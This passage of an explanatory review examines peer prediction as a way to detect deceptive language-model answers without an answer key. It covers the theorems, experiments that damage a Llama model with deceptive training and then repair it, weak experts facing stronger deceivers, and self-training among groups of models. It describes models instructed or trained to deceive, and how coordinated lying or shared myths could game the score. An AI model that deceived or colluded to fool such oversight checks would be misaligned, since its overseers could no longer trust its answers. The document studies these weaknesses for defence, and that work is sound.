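| Total | −16.7 | 34.9 | 33.8 |

The totals include how well each answer predicts itself, which doesn't measure how well it predicts the other models' answers. Without the self-predictions, Ruth scores 19.0, Grace 9.5 and Eve −21.4. These scores identify the deceptive answer but not the best one. The right answer appears to be "all of the above", yet Ruth scored higher than Grace.

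### What the theorems guarantee

In the mathematical model, each participant has a private answer. It can report this answer honestly or use a fixed rule to replace it with another. The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior about how the private answers are related. Under this assumption, Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average score.

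An honest source's average score for a given target is the mutual information between the source's and target's answers, which measures how much knowing one answer reduces uncertainty about the other. The proof works because changing an answer by a fixed rule can't increase this information.

However, the theorem allows some dishonest equilibria to score as high as the honest one. If all participants swap "yes" and "no", and the expert knows it, their answers carry as much information as before and get the same scores. The theorem also counts a sincere mistake as honest. It assumes participants reason as perfect Bayesians, but models trained by trial and error may never reach the honest equilibrium, as Feng and colleagues showed for other peer prediction schemes.

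The second theorem drops the shared prior. Participants and experts can have different priors if these are independent draws from the same population, and if two quantities have limits. I₀ limits how much one participant's answer can raise or lower the log probability of another's. L₀ limits how far two priors can differ in the log probability they give to an answer. With n participants and m experts, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if

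m, n ≥ [16(I₀ + L₀)/ε] × log[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ]

Here ε is the most that anyone can gain by lying, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and |A| is the number of possible answers. The theorem applies to a slightly different version of the algorithm that averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms.

The theorem can require a very large number of participants and experts. Suppose I₀ and L₀ are both 1, so neither kind of difference can exceed a factor of about 2.7. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, a multiple-choice question with four options needs about 1,470 participants and as many experts. If the answers can be any text of up to 1,024 characters, it needs about 1.6 million of each. These are worst-case requirements, so a much smaller group may do well in practice. But the main experiments used between two and 16 participants, too few for the theorem to explain their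 results.

### Repairing a model trained to deceive

For the experiments, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure results. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was told to give false but convincing answers. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about one-sixtieth their size.

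The researchers took a copy of Llama with an accuracy of 50.8% and damaged it by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to repair it by training it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score.

| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Best accuracy after repair | Share of the loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.9% | 62% |
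| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

For comparison, they repeated the repair with an ordinary judge choosing the better answers. Peer prediction with the tiny expert worked better than both a judge of the same size and one with 7 billion parameters.

This result is impressive for such a small expert, but the task was easier than it may sound because three of the four participants were honest copies of the same model. The pool already contained good answers, and the score only had to separate them from the bad ones. The same training hardly changed the accuracy of an undamaged Llama, so the method restored some lost honesty but didn't teach the model anything new.

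The pairs were also fixed before training, so the model could not find new answers that exploited the score. Qiu and colleagues take the result as a sign that peer prediction withstands optimisation pressure, but this training applied very little.

### Weak experts and weak judges

Qiu and colleagues claim that peer prediction gets better at exposing deception as the expert gets weaker relative to the participants. They compared honest and deceptive copies of models with 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters, using experts and judges with between 135 million and 7 billion. They measured how well the scores predicted which answers were honest. Judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked well when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

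They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror, the target to a defendant and the source to an informant. A juror who can work out what happened hardly needs the informant. A juror who can't must rely on the testimony, so an honest informant helps a lot and a dishonest one does a lot of damage, which widens the gap between their scores.

A more direct test is whether correct answers score higher. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and correctness for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. "Consistency" is a simpler method that also needs no answer key.

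| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Consistency | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction was best with small experts and judging with large ones. All the correlations are low, partly because correctness can only be 0 or 1. But with the largest expert, peer prediction favoured wrong answers. A developer with a good judge should therefore probably use it as a judge, and one who wants to use peer prediction has to choose the expert carefully. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, so the method still needs some ground truth.

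The advantage of a weak expert is also less consistent than the main results suggest. In a further test, which paired an honest copy of a model with a deceptive one, the honest copy scored higher between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on which of 36 combinations of expert and participant was used. The highest figure came from an expert with 7 billion parameters grading participants with 1.5 billion, although experts weaker than the participants are supposed to do better.

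The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject. When the researchers averaged both by domain, it was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suspect this is because models' priors differ less in science and mathematics.

Most of the deceptive answers came from models instructed to deceive, and a model that has learned to deceive may do it more subtly. Qiu and colleagues checked this with MisleadLM, a version of Llama-2-7B that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback. Weak experts again did better at telling its answers from those of honest models. This makes the result more convincing, but MisleadLM had learned to fool human evaluators, and none of the experiments trained a model to get high peer prediction scores by lying.

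### Collusion and uninformative agreement

Both theorems cover one participant lying while everybody else is honest, but not several lying together. Suppose all the restaurant customers agree to write "liked it" whatever they think. If the expert still assumes that reviews are honest, each customer scores 0.09, while honest customers average about 0.02. In the first theorem, the expert knows about any such agreement. The expert would be certain of the next review before reading Anna's, so her review would add nothing and she would score zero. A real expert that has seen only three earlier answers may not detect the pattern.

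Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four in which one, two or three participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones, but deceptive participants scored higher when they made up half the group or more. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants scored higher when half the group was deceptive, and results were mixed when three of the four were. With this smaller expert, a participant also tended to score lower if it switched from honesty to deception while the others stayed the same, however many of the others were deceptive.

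These deceptive participants had the same instructions but no joint plan. Models that agreed on a code or a favourite false answer would be harder to catch. In their original work on human reviewers, Miller and colleagues suggested these defences: choosing whom to compare each reviewer with only after all the reviews are in, making reviewers fund one another's payments so that they can't all gain, and hiring an outside expert when the ratings look suspicious. Qiu and colleagues recommend a large and varied group, though they describe this in their slides as more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

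Models can agree for bad reasons without coordinating. If two models learned the same myth from the same websites, each one's answer predicts the other's well, and peer prediction rewards both for repeating the myth. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, study a similar problem among people paid to label data, who may submit a chatbot's answers as their own. If two workers use the same chatbot, their answers will predict each other very well even if neither worker has looked at the task. One remedy is to show the predictor the chatbot's answer beforehand, like the abstract in the study of reviews, so that a worker gains nothing by repeating it.

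Qiu and colleagues checked whether their score was just measuring resemblance to an honest majority. They repeated the comparison with participants from different model families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, and weak experts kept their advantage. Resemblance therefore doesn't fully explain the result, but the score could still reward shared mistakes, because models from different families can repeat the same myth.

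A model that knows about the myth has an even stronger reason to repeat it. Suppose a model knows that the rolling circle turns four times and expects 90% of the other models to say three. The expert gives "three" a probability of 0.6 before seeing the model's answer, 0.8 if the answer is "three" and 0.3 if it is "four". The expected scores are then

answering "three": 0.9 log(0.8/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.2/0.4) = 0.19

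answering "four": 0.9 log(0.3/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.7/0.4) = −0.57

The first theorem excludes this case because it assumes that a participant knows nothing beyond their private answer, whereas this model also knows what mistakes the others will make. Miller and colleagues discuss the same problem with employees who tell the boss what they think the boss believes, and recommend asking separately for the employee's own view and for what they think the boss believes. A model that writes free text could give both in one answer, such as "It turns four times, but most people say three". An expert that understood this sentence would predict the other answers well, so the honest model would earn a high score. A very weak expert might not understand it.

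### Training a group of models on its own answers

In Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, a group of models trains without an expert or an answer key. For each maths problem, the method works as follows:

1. The models answer one after another, and each sees the answers before its own.
2. The last answer serves as the reference, because the model that wrote it had read all the others.
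3. For each earlier answer, the program calculates r, which is how much that answer raises the log probability that its author gives to the final answer.
4. Each earlier model trains on its own answer, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(r/3)). The last model trains on the final answer at full weight.

The order changes in each round of training, so different models get to write the final answer.

After five rounds, three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters improved by an average of 3.0 percentage points on simultaneous equations, 2.2 on competition problems and 4.3 on arithmetic word problems. The gap between how well the models could check answers and how well they could produce them shrank by 26% to 40%. Feng and colleagues report similar gains for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They also report that ordinary self-training and training on majority votes don't account for the improvement.

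The reason the method works is less clear. An answer that raises the final answer's log probability by 3 gets a weight of 0.27, while one that lowers it by 3 gets 0.73. Feng and colleagues reason that models already in line with the group should change little, while the others should move towards it. But each earlier model trains on its own answer, not the final one, so the formula, taken literally, gives the most reinforcement to the answers that fit the group's conclusion worst. The improvement may come largely from each model's turns in last place, when it trains on an answer it wrote after reading the other models' answers.

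The score also lacks the incentive for honesty that Miller and colleagues designed. The last model reads the earlier answers before writing its own, so a persuasive mistake can become the group's conclusion. The answer containing the mistake will then predict that conclusion very well, and the last model will train on the mistake at full weight.
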